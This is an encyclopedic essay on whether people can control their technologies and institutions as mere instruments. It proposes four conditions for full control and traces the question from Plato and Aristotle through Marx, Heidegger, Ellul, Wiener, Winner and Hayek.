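# How people and their technologies make each other, and what this means for control

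## What it means to treat a technology as a mere instrument

People make technologies, institutions and traditions, which in turn help to shape the people who live with them. Philosophers, historians and economists have argued since the nineteenth century about how far this shaping goes, and whether it leaves anyone able to use a human creation purely as a tool. The worry dates back at least to Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue of the fourth century BC, in which Socrates tells of an Egyptian god, Theuth, who invents writing and brings it to King Thamus. The king answers that an inventor "is not always the best judge" of what an invention will do for its users.

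In the fuller text on Perseus, a digital library of classical works, Theuth presents arithmetic, geometry, astronomy, draughts, dice and, most important, letters. He promises that letters will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus expects the reverse, because people who trust in writing will stop practising their memory, and pupils who read a great deal without a teacher will seem to know things they do not. He attributes Theuth's mistake to a father's affection for his invention. Socrates adds that once a text has left its author, a reader who questions it gets the same answer every time. He also says that a text reaches people who understand it and people who do not, and that its author has to defend it when they abuse it.

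Thamus has made two points here. The first is that an inventor may judge the invention badly. Someone else could still judge it well, and Thamus plainly thinks he can. Aristotle, Plato's pupil, agreed. In a passage that Classical Wisdom reprints, he says that the occupant judges a house better than its builder, and the pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter. If this were the only problem, authority could pass from the maker to the user or the ruler, and the invention would stay a tool. But Thamus also predicts that writing will change its users and that they won't notice, because they will feel wiser, which makes them doubtful judges too.

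### The instrumental view

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* defines technology broadly, as all the fabricated means that people use for practical ends, together with the ways they devise and produce them. The instrumental view is that a technology, in this sense, is a neutral means to purposes its user already has. Most people hold something like this view without having argued for it. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, in *Critical Theory of Technology* (1991), calls it the most widely accepted view, and the dominant one among modern governments.

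An early form of this view appears in Aristotle's *Politics*, which divides instruments into the living and the lifeless. For a ship's pilot, the rudder is a lifeless instrument and the look-out man is a living one. Aristotle, who defended slavery, also counts a slave as a living instrument. The purpose comes from the art, such as steering or weaving, rather than from its instruments, and it limits how many tools the craftsman needs and how large they should be. Aristotle remarks that if a shuttle could weave by itself, master workmen would not need servants and masters would not need slaves. In this view, automation replaces the people who carry out orders but doesn't change the position of the person who gives them.

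Treating a technology as a mere instrument also means assuming that the user's abilities come before the tool. In *On the Parts of Animals*, Aristotle rejects the earlier philosopher Anaxagoras's view that humans are the most intelligent animals because they have hands. He argues that nature gave hands to the animal that was already intelligent enough to use them, just as it makes more sense to give a flute to a flute-player than to teach a flute's owner to play. The analogy is odd, since people need a flute to become flute-players.

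Aristotle also knew of a case that fits his scheme badly. People adopted coined money as a convenience for exchange. Once they had it, he says, an art of getting money grew up that has no natural limit, and some people came to treat money as an end and every other skill, including medicine and generalship, as a means of getting more of it. He blamed people's unlimited desires rather than the coins, but by his own account the art arose only after the coins did.

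Modern versions of the view differ from Aristotle's in one respect. Feenberg (2003), in *What Is Philosophy of Technology?*, a lecture to undergraduates in Japan, explains that for the Greeks a craft came with its proper purpose included, whereas modern common sense leaves the purpose to the user. A gun will serve a bank robber or a police officer. Feenberg's earlier book separates four things that people usually mean when they call technology neutral, a claim that some philosophers still defend:

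- A technology is indifferent to the ends for which people employ it.
- It works the same under any political system ("a hammer is a hammer").
- It rests on causal knowledge that is true everywhere.
- One standard, efficiency, measures it everywhere.

Anyone who accepts all four will see values other than efficiency mainly as outside limits on technology, with no part in its design. For example, a society may give up a reproductive technology out of respect for the sacredness of life, and lose efficiency as a result.

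### Four conditions of full control

To call a technology neutral is to make a claim about the technology. To say that somebody controls it as a mere instrument is to claim more, because that is also a matter of who the controller is and what has grown up around the thing. Full instrumental control means control that meets four conditions:

- Fixed purpose: the tool does not alter the purpose for which people took it up.
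- Undiminished controller: whoever is in control keeps the ability to judge the tool and to act on that judgment.
- Foreseeable effects: the controller can tell in advance, near enough, what using the tool will do.
- Power to withdraw: the controller can stop using the tool at a bearable cost.

This breakdown is original to this reference. The closest earlier version is in *Autonomous Technology*, where the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) listed three assumptions behind the modern dream of mastery: that people know best what they have made, that they have it firmly under control, and that it is neutral. Winner thought all three were plainly reasonable but no longer safe to rely on. His list has no separate entry for the condition of the person in control, which is what worried Thamus.

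A carpenter using a hammer easily meets all four conditions. She still wants to join the same two boards after an hour of hammering. She can see whether the nail has gone in straight. She knows what a blow will do to the nail or to her thumb. If she decides she prefers screws, she can put the hammer away. Years of hammering may shape her arm, and perhaps her taste in joints, but they don't stop her doing what she set out to do.

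A city's road network is harder to treat as a mere instrument. Suppose a council builds one to shorten the trips its residents already make. Within a generation, shops and houses have moved to where the roads go, and residents want to make new trips, such as to a supermarket on the ring road. The network's purpose has changed, and so have the people who control it. Most voters now drive, the council employs a highways department, and few people know from experience what the city would be like with fewer cars. The engineers forecast the traffic on the new bridge quite well, but nobody forecast that the corner shop would close. The council can close a street, but it cannot withdraw the whole network because too many homes now can't be reached without it. It still has real control, since it sets speed limits and decides what to build next, but of a lesser kind than the carpenter's.

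Winner counts freeways among the large systems that seem to grow by their own momentum. In *Determining technology*, Swer (2014) draws a more general contrast between self-contained artefacts, which users handle directly, and large technological systems, which have people among their components and where it is far less clear who is guiding them. Swer suspects that this difference partly explains the disagreement, since people who take the instrumental view tend to study artefacts and their opponents tend to study systems.

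### Weak and strong co-constitution

Co-constitution is the process in which people and their technologies, institutions or traditions each shape what the other becomes. In the weak form of the idea, each influences the other, but we can still describe them separately. In the strong form, neither would be what it is without the other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Ethics and Information Technology* distinguishes two views of how technology and society make each other. Constructivists, who study how social groups shape technologies, say that the two "co-construct" each other. A design results from choices that could have gone otherwise, users do unexpected things with the product, and the product then limits or extends what they can do. Phenomenologists, who study the conditions under which things appear to people as the things they are, say that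 technology and society "co-constitute" each other, meaning that each is an ongoing condition of the other being what it is. In the encyclopedia's example, a person who carries a mobile phone is, to everybody else, someone within reach, and so a different person to them than she would be without it.

The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler takes the strong form furthest. He reverses Aristotle's example of the flute-player by arguing that humans and tools came into being together, so there was never a finished human who then picked up a tool. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Vaccari objects that Stiegler relies on notions of inscription and transmission that biologists have severely criticised.

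The weak form puts all four conditions at risk but refutes none of them on its own. Tools influence people's purposes and skills to different degrees, which researchers have to establish case by case. Some of this influence is harmless or even intended. A person may buy a piano, for example, to become someone who cares about music. Mutual influence most threatens the condition of foreseeable effects, because forecasters have to predict how people will respond to a technology, and those people will have changed somewhat by the time they respond. It affects the power to withdraw only where jobs, habits or buildings have come to depend on the technology.

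The strong form threatens, in principle, both the fixed purpose and the undiminished controller. If no purpose exists in finished form before the technology, there is nothing for the technology to leave unaltered. To call the controller "undiminished", we must compare her with who she was beforehand, and the strong form leaves no such person for the comparison. A technology can still form people without weakening them, and readers may well judge better than people with trained memories, as Theuth argued. The strong form also changes what withdrawal means, because a society that gave up writing would become different from both its literate self and the society that existed before writing. The strong form has no direct bearing on foresight, since two things could make each other what they are in perfectly predictable ways.

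### Where the rival theories stand

Feenberg's lecture sorts theories of technology by how they answer two questions. The first is whether technology is neutral or carries values. The second is whether people decide the next step in its development or that development follows its own laws.

| | Autonomous | Humanly controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Determinism: technology advances by its own laws and serves universal human needs | Instrumentalism: technology is a tool for whatever its users want |
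| Value-laden | Substantivism: technology brings one way of life with it, devoted to efficiency and power | Critical theory: people can choose among technologies that frame different ways of life |

The instrumental view is at the top right of Feenberg's table. Technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and drives social change, is at the top left, but Feenberg adds that most substantivists are also determinists, including the most famous, the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. Determinists in the top row have usually expected progress, while substantivists have usually expected something worse. Swer separates strict determinism, which hardly anyone has held, from a looser kind on which technology shapes or limits social change. On the strict version, the present state of technology and the laws of nature allow only one social future.

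Feenberg tests the instrumental and determinist views of technology against the case of Japan under the Meiji emperor in the late nineteenth century. The state took the instrumental view, importing Western technology to increase its power while intending to keep its traditional values. Before long, the technology appeared to be undermining the values it was meant to serve. This seems to support determinism, although Japan remained somewhat distinctive. How distinctive is disputed, and Feenberg leaves the result open.

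Feenberg's own position, critical theory, is unusual in holding that people can control technology, through law and more democratic design, but that this does not make it a tool. When a legislature decides whether citizens may own guns, it is choosing between two social worlds, which is different from deciding how to use a gun. Feenberg concludes that even where human control is possible, "it is not instrumental control".

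The table has no cell for the social construction of technology, the view that social groups settle what a technology is, what it is for and which design wins. In *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society* (2020), Ibo van de Poel groups it with theories that treat technology as a human product, open to choice, with values that depend on the design. That would put it at the bottom right, next to critical theory. The fit is loose, because several groups may settle a design between them without any one of them controlling it, and the maker may be just one of those groups. Van de Poel prefers another kind of theory, co-evolution, in which neither technology nor society determines the other. Co-evolution and co-constitution each belong partly in both of the table's columns.

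All these positions appear in arguments about AI. Van de Poel observes that scientists, firms and governments that present AI as inescapable treat it as autonomous, while the European expert group that published ethical principles for its design in 2019 treated it as something people make and can make differently. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* finds a similar split in the United States. Academic specialists favour social shaping or construction, but virtually every influential figure who talks about AI describes it as out of control in some way.

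### The argument against full control

Van de Poel's account of co-evolution contains most of the material for a general argument. The needs and values of a society evolve along with its technology, some aspects of a technology become very hard to change, and new technologies have consequences that nobody intended. Combined with the four conditions, these claims give the following:

1. Someone has full instrumental control of a technology only if its purpose is fixed, the controller is undiminished, its effects are foreseeable and the controller has the power to withdraw it. (Conceptual.)
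2. When a whole society takes up a technology, the technology changes what people want from it. (Empirical.)
3. If a technology changes what people want from it, its purpose is not fixed. (Conceptual.)
4. The technology also weakens some of the skills, knowledge or institutions with which people judge and direct it. (Empirical.)
5. People cannot foresee such changes well enough to plan for them. (Empirical.)
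6. By the time the changes are plain, people depend on the technology too heavily to withdraw it at a bearable cost. (Empirical.)
7. Therefore nobody has full instrumental control of a technology that a whole society has taken up. (Conclusion.)

Premise 1 is a definition, so a critic can call it too demanding but cannot refute it with facts. Because it requires all four conditions, only one has to fail for the argument to work, and a defender of full control must show that all four hold for the technology in question. The conclusion does not apply to hammers, and it does not rule out partial control.

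The empirical premises are generalisations that historians, economists and psychologists can test, and each could be true of one technology, such as roads, and false of another, such as refrigerators. If strong co-constitution is right, people's wants never exist in finished form apart from their technologies, and no survey is needed to show that the wants depend on them. But premise 2 would then rest on a disputed philosophical thesis.

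Premise 3 matters more than it may seem to, because people can describe the same purpose broadly or narrowly. If the purpose of the road network is getting about, building more roads will not change it, but if the purpose is getting to the shops and workplaces that existed when the council began, it changed long ago. The same problem arises with Feenberg's example of fast food, which he considers an unintended cultural change because it has displaced the family dinner. He supposes an instrumentalist would reply that well-prepared fast food still nourishes people and spares them needless social complications. Feenberg answers that this reply already treats eating as the intake of calories, which leaves out any other purpose the family dinner served.

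## From Marx to Winner, 1857–1977: makers changed by what they make

Aristotle put the user's abilities before the tool, and the craftsman's purpose before the work. In the nineteenth century several German writers reversed that order. They had learned from the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel that the mind comes to know itself by producing things and recognising itself in them, but they gave work and tools most of the role he had given the mind. Grigenti (2016) notes in *Ernst Kapp* that the philosopher Ernst Cassirer traced this line from Hegel to Marx and Kapp as early as 1930.

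### Work that changes the worker

Karl Marx drafted the introduction to the *Grundrisse*, the notebooks in which he worked out his economics, in the late summer of 1857. In it he attacks the view, which he finds obvious and trite, that people have needs, produce things to meet them, and then use those things up.

Marx argues that production supplies an object and also determines how people consume it. Hunger is hunger, he says, but someone who eats cooked meat with a knife and fork has a different hunger from someone who bolts raw meat with hands and teeth. Production also creates the desire for the object, because people come to want things by encountering them, just as works of art create a public able to enjoy art. Consumption affects production in turn. A railway on which no trains run is only potentially a railway, and producers would have nothing to aim at if nobody wanted anything.

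If Marx is right, a technology partly shapes what people want from it. His example of art supports this better than his example of hunger. People who eat with cutlery and people who eat raw meat both want to stop being hungry, so a defender of the instrumental view can say that cutlery is a new means to an old end. This is harder to say of art, because nobody wanted string quartets before they existed. The defender could appeal to a general desire for amusement, but that description is so broad that a quartet and a card game serve the same purpose.

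In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx turns from the consumer to the worker. By acting on the world and changing it, the worker "at the same time changes his own nature" and develops dormant powers. Marx says that bees build their cells with more skill than many architects show, but that even the worst architect imagines the building before constructing it. The worker likewise starts with a purpose and has to subordinate his will to it until the job is finished.

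The two claims are compatible because they concern different stretches of time. During one job, the purpose comes first and doesn't change. Over a career, or several generations, the jobs people can imagine depend on powers that earlier jobs developed. An architect who has spent twenty years working with reinforced concrete imagines buildings that would not occur to a stonemason. She may have full instrumental control of each building, but nobody has that kind of control over architecture as a whole.

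Marx adds that in a capitalist's workshop, the worker is under the capitalist's control and the capitalist owns the product. The capitalist makes boots to sell them for more than they cost him, not for their own sake. So the work may change the worker's nature while serving the capitalist's purpose, which need not change. An owner could therefore meet the condition of the undiminished controller even if his factory diminishes everyone else in it.

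Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels extended the idea from the working life to the species. Anaxagoras and Aristotle had disagreed about whether hands or intelligence came first. In a chapter of *Dialectics of Nature* that he drafted in 1876 and left unfinished, Engels argues that they developed together. In his account, once some apes walked upright, their hands were free for new operations. These operations developed the muscles and eventually the bones, and the next generation inherited the improvement. Shared work gave these creatures something to say to one another. Work and speech then enlarged the brain, and the larger brain improved both. Engels concludes that the hand is "not only the organ of labour, it is also the product ...".

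Biologists have since given up the idea that children inherit what their parents' muscles gain from exercise, but Engels's loop does not depend on it. If tools help their users survive, individuals whose hands are better at using them will tend to leave more descendants, so the tools will still have shaped the hand.

Engels also wrote vividly about unforeseen effects, warning that nature takes revenge for every human conquest of it. People in Mesopotamia, Greece and Asia Minor cleared forests for farmland and so lost the places that collected and held moisture. Italians in the Alps used up the pine forests on the southern slopes, unaware that this would ruin the local dairy industry, leave their springs dry for most of the year and send worse floods down to the plains in the rainy season. The men who worked on the steam engine in the seventeenth century had no idea that it would revolutionise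 society. Another of his examples is wrong, which shows that even in hindsight it can be hard to tell what a technology has done. Like many doctors of his day, Engels believed that potatoes spread scrofula, a tuberculosis of the neck glands, but it is a disease of badly fed people, whether or not they eat potatoes.

Engels was nevertheless optimistic about control. He thought scientists were learning to predict the remote natural effects of production, and that people would gradually learn to predict its social effects by studying history. But they would also need a reason to use this knowledge. Spanish planters in Cuba burned the forest on the mountainsides because the ash would fertilise one generation of very profitable coffee trees. Tropical rain then washed the soil off the rock, which Engels suggested did not matter to the planters. He concluded that control requires a complete revolution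 in the way society produces things.

This distinguishes ignorance from indifference, which the condition that effects be foreseeable does not do alone. But the remedy has a poor record. The Soviet Union had already had such a revolution when its planners diverted the rivers that feed the Aral Sea to irrigate cotton. Their own experts expected the sea to shrink, and it lost most of its water within a few decades.

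### Kapp and the American axe

Ernst Kapp was a classical scholar and schoolteacher who had to leave Germany in 1849 because of his liberal opinions. He settled in Texas, where he met a backwoodsman with a philosophy of the axe and chaired a society of German settlers that campaigned against slavery. After returning to Germany, he published *Grundlinien einer Philosophie der Technik* (1877), which made him the founder of the philosophy of technology.

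Kapp's central idea is organ projection. People unconsciously carry over the form, working and proportions of their own bodies into the things they make, and notice the likeness only afterwards. He attributes the excellence of the American axe to its proportions, which faithfully copy those of the human arm. People can then use the tool to understand the organ it came from, as physiologists understood nerves better by comparing them to telegraph cables. In self-consciousness, he writes, "knowledge of an exterior is transformed into knowledge of an interior" (English translation, quoted in Stewart 2019, *Human Organs*). Kapp took his cue from a meeting of the Berlin Philosophical Society in the early 1860s. In *Selections from Elements of a Philosophy of Technology* he recalls a speaker there who described the human being as its own creator. The socialist Ferdinand Lassalle agreed, and called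 this "absolute self-production" the most profound thing about humankind.

Kapp's theory works better for axes than for wheels, which have no obvious model in the body. Harun Maye and Leander Scholz, who edited the German text in 2015, admit that its metaphysical assumptions are easy to criticise. The claim that people understand themselves through their devices doesn't depend on those assumptions, but this way of understanding can either inform or mislead the person in control. Doctors learned something true by comparing the heart to a pump, while seventeenth-century thinkers went wrong, as Kapp complained, in taking the whole body for clockwork. They took the state for clockwork too, which Kapp thought politically dangerous because a machine needs an operator and its parts can only receive orders. A controller who gets their idea of a person from the machine is not well placed to judge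 what the machine does to people.

### Heidegger on the wish for mastery

Kapp thought that people find themselves in what they make. Heidegger thought that in the modern age this had become a delusion, in which people seem to meet only themselves wherever they look. He nevertheless begins *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954) by accepting as correct the instrumental view that technology is a means to an end and a human activity. He says this is correct even of jet aircraft and power plants. But he thinks a correct statement may still miss what a thing essentially is, so he asks what a means is.

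A means brings something about, so Heidegger turns to Aristotle's four causes. A silver chalice owes its existence to the silver, the form of a chalice, the rite it is for, and the silversmith. Heidegger argues that the Greeks saw these causes as together letting something appear that was not there before, rather than as forces producing an effect. He therefore calls making a kind of "revealing", and concludes that technology is a way of revealing too. That is, a technology is partly a way for things to show up as things of a certain sort.

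Modern technology, according to Heidegger, reveals things by making demands on them. An old windmill turns when the wind blows and stores nothing, whereas a mining company treats land as a coal deposit and stockpiles the coal so that heat is available on call. The old wooden bridge over the Rhine joined one bank to the other, but the hydroelectric plant makes the river into a supplier of water pressure. Even as part of the landscape, the Rhine is available on call for tour groups that the holiday industry sends to inspect it. He calls things revealed in this way *Bestand*, or "standing-reserve", meaning roughly stock held ready to be ordered.

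People come close to being stock themselves, as the phrase "human resources" suggests. A forester may walk the same paths as his grandfather did, but whether he knows it or not, he now works to the orders of a timber industry that supplies paper for newspapers and magazines. Heidegger calls this outlook *Gestell*, which his translator translates as "Enframing". It is not a machine, and nobody decided on it. People take part in it, but they do not control how things appear to them.

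Lastly, Heidegger argues that the wish to control technology is itself characteristic of modern technology, which he thinks regulates and secures things. People who think of technology as an instrument suppose that everything depends on handling it properly, and the more it seems to slip away from them, the more urgently they want to master it. But they are then treating technology as one more thing to regulate and secure, and so stay "held fast in the will to master it".

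Some policies fit Heidegger's view well. A government that limits carbon dioxide by issuing tradable permits treats the atmosphere as storage space and shares it out. The view fits badly when villagers stop a dam because they want their river left as it is. They have controlled a technology by ranking something above the river's yield. Heidegger could reply that the river will now become a nature reserve, on call for visitors, and sometimes it will. But if he gives that reply every time, no act of control can ever count against him, and we learn how he uses the word "mastery" but not much about dams. The wish for control is also much older than the outlook he blames for it. King Thamus wanted to restrain writing, though he did not regard memory as stock.

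People may still control technology even if nobody controls how things appear to them. A government can close a power station without having chosen to see rivers as sources of power.

The last step still gives reason to worry about the controller's judgment. Heidegger fears that people will derive all their standards from ordering, so that inefficiency would be the worst fault they could find in a power plant. Plunkett (2024), in *Technology, Dwelling, and Nature as “Resource”*, reads him as making a larger claim, that the modern way of disclosing the world keeps people from encountering their own essence and living in the light of it. Readers who doubt that human beings have an essence can reject the larger claim and still worry about where people get their standards.

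### Arendt, Ellul and Simondon

Hannah Arendt had studied with Heidegger, but in *The Human Condition* (1958) she allowed people more freedom than he did. She argued that everything people come into contact with, including the things they have made, becomes a condition of their existence. She therefore had little patience with the debate over whether people should adjust to machines or machines to people. In her view, people adjusted to an environment of machines as soon as they designed them. But she also held that no set of conditions completely determines what people will do.

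Arendt also explains why control looks easier than it is. She distinguishes work, which is making a durable thing to a plan, from action, which is beginning something new among other people. The maker of a table can foresee the result and destroy it if it disappoints her, but nobody can foresee or undo an action in this way, because others take it up and respond as they please. The four conditions describe work quite well. Introducing a technology to a whole society is more like action, even when the workshop that makes every copy of the device is fully under control.

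The French sociologist Jacques Ellul saw much less room for choice. His subject in *La Technique* (1954), published in English as *The Technological Society* in 1964, is every method that people have rationally developed for efficiency, in administration, propaganda and sport as much as in engineering. He argues that once people have measured which method is the most efficient, they adopt it without really choosing. He also argues that technique augments itself, because each new method makes others possible and creates problems that only further methods can solve. Cars, for example, cause congestion, which traffic engineers then manage with signals, sensors and software. Thousands of people make small improvements, but none of them directs the whole process, and it does not reverse.

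The American sociologist Robert K. Merton, quoted by Mars Hill Audio, said that technique "transforms ends into means", so that people value what they once prized for its own sake only if it helps to achieve something else. He said it also turns means into ends, so that know-how acquires an ultimate value.

The weak point in Ellul's argument is the claim that measurement ends choice. A method can be efficient only for a given purpose. One surgeon may count how many patients are alive after five years and another how many can climb stairs, and they may then prefer different operations. Measurement settles the matter only after someone has decided what to measure. A defender of Ellul could answer that organisations tend to make that decision early and never reconsider it, which is probably true of some hospitals but not others.

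Ellul disagreed sharply with Engels about the remedy. He thought it useless to blame capitalism, because a revolutionary government would also want the most efficient methods. In 1918, for example, Lenin had urged Soviet industry to try the Taylor system, an American method of timing and standardising each movement of a worker.

Another French philosopher, Gilbert Simondon, complains in *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958) that educated people hold two incompatible attitudes toward machines. They regard machines as lumps of matter that happen to be useful, but also imagine them as robots with hostile intentions that would be safest kept as slaves. He attributes both attitudes to ignorance of how machines work.

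In Simondon's example, the fins on early air-cooled engines only cooled the cylinder, while on later engines they also stiffened the cylinder head against the pressure of the gas. Designers arrived at this by finding out what the parts could do together, which is quite different from giving orders to a slave. Simondon also denied that the most automatic machine is the most advanced. He preferred machines that stay open to information from outside, and he compared the people who work with them to the conductor of an orchestra. Marx had traced the worker's alienation to the owner's possession of the machine. Simondon thought that owners were alienated from it too, since a banker understands it no better than the operator does, and he proposed technical education as the remedy.

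Ellul could only have seen a national programme of technical education as more technique. Arendt would have thought it beside the point, since someone who knows everything about an engine may still have to discuss with her neighbours where the road should go. These thinkers disagree partly because they are considering things of different sizes. Simondon's comparison of a person to a conductor is believable for a single engine, because one person can follow how all its parts work together. Ellul was considering the whole body of methods that a society uses, and it is hard to say from what position anyone could direct that.

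### The purpose put into the machine

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always intervene in what it does. His evidence was IBM's checkers (draughts) program. Between games, it reviewed earlier ones and changed how much weight it gave to factors such as the number and mobility of the pieces. After ten to twenty hours, it could beat its programmer.

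Wiener accepted that people can in principle understand any machine they build, but he worried that they may do so too late. A driver who needs a minute to see a wall has no effective control of the car, however good the brakes are. Wiener compared such a person to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are. In another example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

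The factory also illustrates a second problem, which is that a machine follows its instructions literally. Wiener recalls W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes on a talisman for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. A learning machine trained for nuclear war on a war game might likewise win on points while sacrificing the nation. Wiener writes that when people cannot intervene in time, they had better check beforehand that the purpose they have given the machine is the one "which we really desire".

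Like Simondon, Wiener rejected the model of the slave, but for a different reason. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, and Wiener held that nobody can be completely both. Clever Greek slaves must often have managed their duller Roman masters. Aristotle's living instrument is therefore a bad model for control when the instrument is intelligent, which is when the model would be most useful.

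Wiener's warning casts doubt on two of the four conditions, foreseeable effects and the power to withdraw. In his examples, the human purpose doesn't change. The father wants his son alive both before and after the wish, and the owner of the bottle factory wants to make money throughout. But suppose the owner stays in business and, after years of record figures, comes to believe that a good factory is simply one that makes a great many bottles. The purpose built into the machine is now the one he really desires, so he passes Wiener's test, even though he would have thought this belief foolish when he built the factory.

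### Winner and reverse adaptation

Much of Winner's *Autonomous Technology* is about cases like this second owner. Winner came to the topic at the University of California at Berkeley, whose leaders, by his account, had defined it as a vast mechanism for research, training and social service. In December 1964 he heard the student leader Mario Savio tell a crowd from the steps of Sproul Hall that they had to put their bodies upon the gears and make the machine stop. Winner later saw a contradiction in wanting to resist an institution he was fond of.

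Political scientists usually ask who governs, but Winner asks "What governs?" in a passage reproduced in The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*. He wants to know whether an advanced technological society has requirements that prevail whoever holds office. Reverse adaptation, his term for adjusting ends to suit the available means, is one way this could happen. On the instrumental view, people have an end, find a means to it, and put the means away when they have finished. Winner describes how large technical organisations reverse this. They may control their own markets, influence the politicians who regulate them, stimulate the needs they serve, or discover a crisis that calls for their expansion. An organisation that has completed its task may also look for a new mission to match its existing capabilities.

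NASA illustrates that last pattern. In July 1969 it achieved the goal President Kennedy had set of landing a man on the moon. It then had launch sites, experienced engineers and contractors all over the country, and a shrinking budget. Planners proposed a space station, a reusable shuttle to supply it, and eventually a flight to Mars. The Nixon administration would not pay for the station or for Mars. The shuttle survived without a station to supply because NASA now presented it as a cheap way to launch satellites, based on forecasts of dozens of flights a year. Nixon approved it in January 1972, and the government later moved most of its satellites onto the shuttle, which never flew more than nine times in a year.

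Ordinary human purposes are enough to explain this story. Engineers wanted to go on building spacecraft, contractors wanted orders, members of Congress wanted jobs in their districts, and the president did not want to be the man who ended American spaceflight. None of them needed to want the outcome as a whole, so the objection that machines cannot want anything does not answer Winner.

A better objection is that organisations without much technology behave in the same way. The March of Dimes, an American charity, was founded to fight polio and turned to birth defects once a vaccine had mostly defeated the disease. But the charity could have taken up almost any illness, while NASA's launch pads and rocket engineers were good for very little except spaceflight. Large technical systems narrow the choice of new ends and make it harder to choose none. This claim is weaker than the claim that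 means determine ends, but it is easier to defend.

Reverse adaptation puts pressure on decision-makers, but they sometimes resist it. In 1971 Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner, although the project had a government programme, a large contractor and thousands of jobs behind it.

### The charge of determinism

Critics have accused both Ellul and Heidegger of technological determinism. If they believed in its strict form, which allows only one future, it is unclear why they wrote warnings. Ellul answered the charge in a foreword to the American edition of his book. He said he was describing what would happen if people gave up their responsibilities and aimed at nothing but success within a technical civilisation, and that the pressures he described would become necessities only in that case.

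The answer clears Ellul of the strict form, but it fits less well with the rest of the book, where the most efficient method wins without anybody choosing it. It also leaves governments with little to do, because any organised attempt to control technique would need techniques of its own. Ellul thinks individuals who recognise the situation can still be free, but he does not explain how large numbers of them could act together without becoming another efficient organisation. The cancelled airliner is also a difficulty for his argument, because Congress turned down a faster way to travel.

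Heidegger needs a different defence, because he holds that the outlook came before the machines and never says that machines drive society. He points out that physicists were already treating nature as something to calculate in the seventeenth century, long before power machinery. He also denies that the outlook is "a fate that compels", and he rejects both blind enthusiasm for technology and helpless rebellion against it. He thinks people become free in relation to the outlook by noticing that it is only one way for things to appear.

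So the charge of determinism, as his critics usually put it, doesn't apply to him. But he also writes that human activity can never directly counter the danger, and he places what hope he has in reflection and the arts. He gives no reason to think that a law or a better design would help. Someone who wants to know what to do about a dam can still complain that he offers no practical help, even without calling him a determinist.

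## Institutions and traditions that form the people who use them, 1947–2019

NASA's organisation kept it going after the moon landing as much as its stock of rockets did. Organisations, laws, markets and customs are human products too, and people often speak of using them. A government uses the tax system to discourage smoking, and a company uses bonuses to get reports in on time. But unlike an axe, which is still an axe when nobody is holding it, a market or a marriage consists largely of what people do and expect of one another, so whatever changes those people also changes the institution.

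### Hayek and the mind that would redesign civilisation

The economist F. A. Hayek argued for decades against central planning, mostly because no planner could gather the scattered knowledge that prices convey (some researchers now class AI models with markets as social technologies for a similar reason). In a 1958 paper, later the second chapter of *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he added an argument about the planner's own mind. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2019) reprints the central passage, in which Hayek rejects as "fundamentally false" the idea that people already had minds able to conceive of civilisation and then set out to create it. He says the mind is "itself a pattern constantly changing" as people try to adapt to their surroundings.

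People reason with concepts, habits and rules that they learned before they could assess them. In Hayek's view, those rules have survived generations of trial and reflect experience that nobody wrote down and no one person now has in full. A planner who wants to replace all the rules must therefore reason with a mind they have formed, without knowing everything the rules do.

Hayek credits the British philosophers of the eighteenth century with explaining how order can arise without a designer. In a later chapter, the source of the Center for Economic Liberty's *Freedom Reason and Tradition* (2014), he quotes the remark that nations stumble on establishments that are "the result of human action but not the execution of human design". Elsewhere he gives the example of a path through wild country, where the first walkers each pick their own way, later ones follow the easiest tracks, and eventually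 a path forms that nobody planned. He calls the opposite attitude constructivism, and *Hayek on the Role of Reason in Human Affairs* describes its core as a demand to be free of every belief that people cannot rationally justify.

The argument applies to Hayek's mind as much as to the planner's. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Hayek's The Constitution of Liberty* (2016) asks whether he can avoid relativism if every mind is "a product of the civilization in which it has grown up". He probably can, because a standard that people learned from their civilisation may still be a good one. Someone who learned arithmetic at school can find a mistake in the school's accounts, but by the same reasoning a legislature can find a mistake in an inherited law. The argument therefore works best against replacing all the rules at once, and Hayek himself was not always so cautious. In 1979 he published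 a model constitution with a kind of legislative assembly that no nation had ever developed. Citizens would vote for it once in their lives, at 45, electing people of their own age for fifteen years.

### How a habit becomes a fact of life

In *Society as a Human Product* (1966), an extract from their book *The Social Construction of Reality*, the sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann describe how people absorb their civilisation. They imagine a man on a desert island trying to build a canoe out of matchsticks. He soon has a routine, which saves him from deciding every step afresh. When two people develop routines together, and each comes to expect certain acts from a certain kind of person, they have founded an institution. At this stage they have almost full instrumental control of it, because they remember why they do things this way and can stop at any time.

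Then they have children. The children did not make the arrangement and cannot remember a time before it, so they take it as given, much as they do the landscape. A small child thinks that a thing's name belongs to the thing. The parents change as well. They used to say "There we go again", but now they say "This is how these things are done", and if they say this to their children often enough, they come to believe it.

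Berger and Luckmann divide the process into three parts that go on at the same time. People produce a society through what they do (externalisation), they experience it as an objective reality (objectivation), and new members absorb it as they grow up (internalisation), so society also produces people. A society lasts only as long as people keep producing it.

People could therefore, in principle, end any institution by no longer taking part in it, but they usually have to stop together. Sweden managed this in September 1967, when its drivers moved from the left side of the road to the right early one Sunday morning, after years of preparation. More than four in five voters had rejected the change in 1955. Even so, the switch was easier than ending an institution that has shaped what people want, since few drivers thought that driving on the left was part of a good life.

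### Preferences that institutions produce

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes asked his readers to imagine men who had sprung out of the earth fully grown, like mushrooms. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, complains that most economists have treated buyers and sellers this way, without asking how they came to want what they want. Preferences are endogenous when they come partly from the institution or technology meant to serve them.

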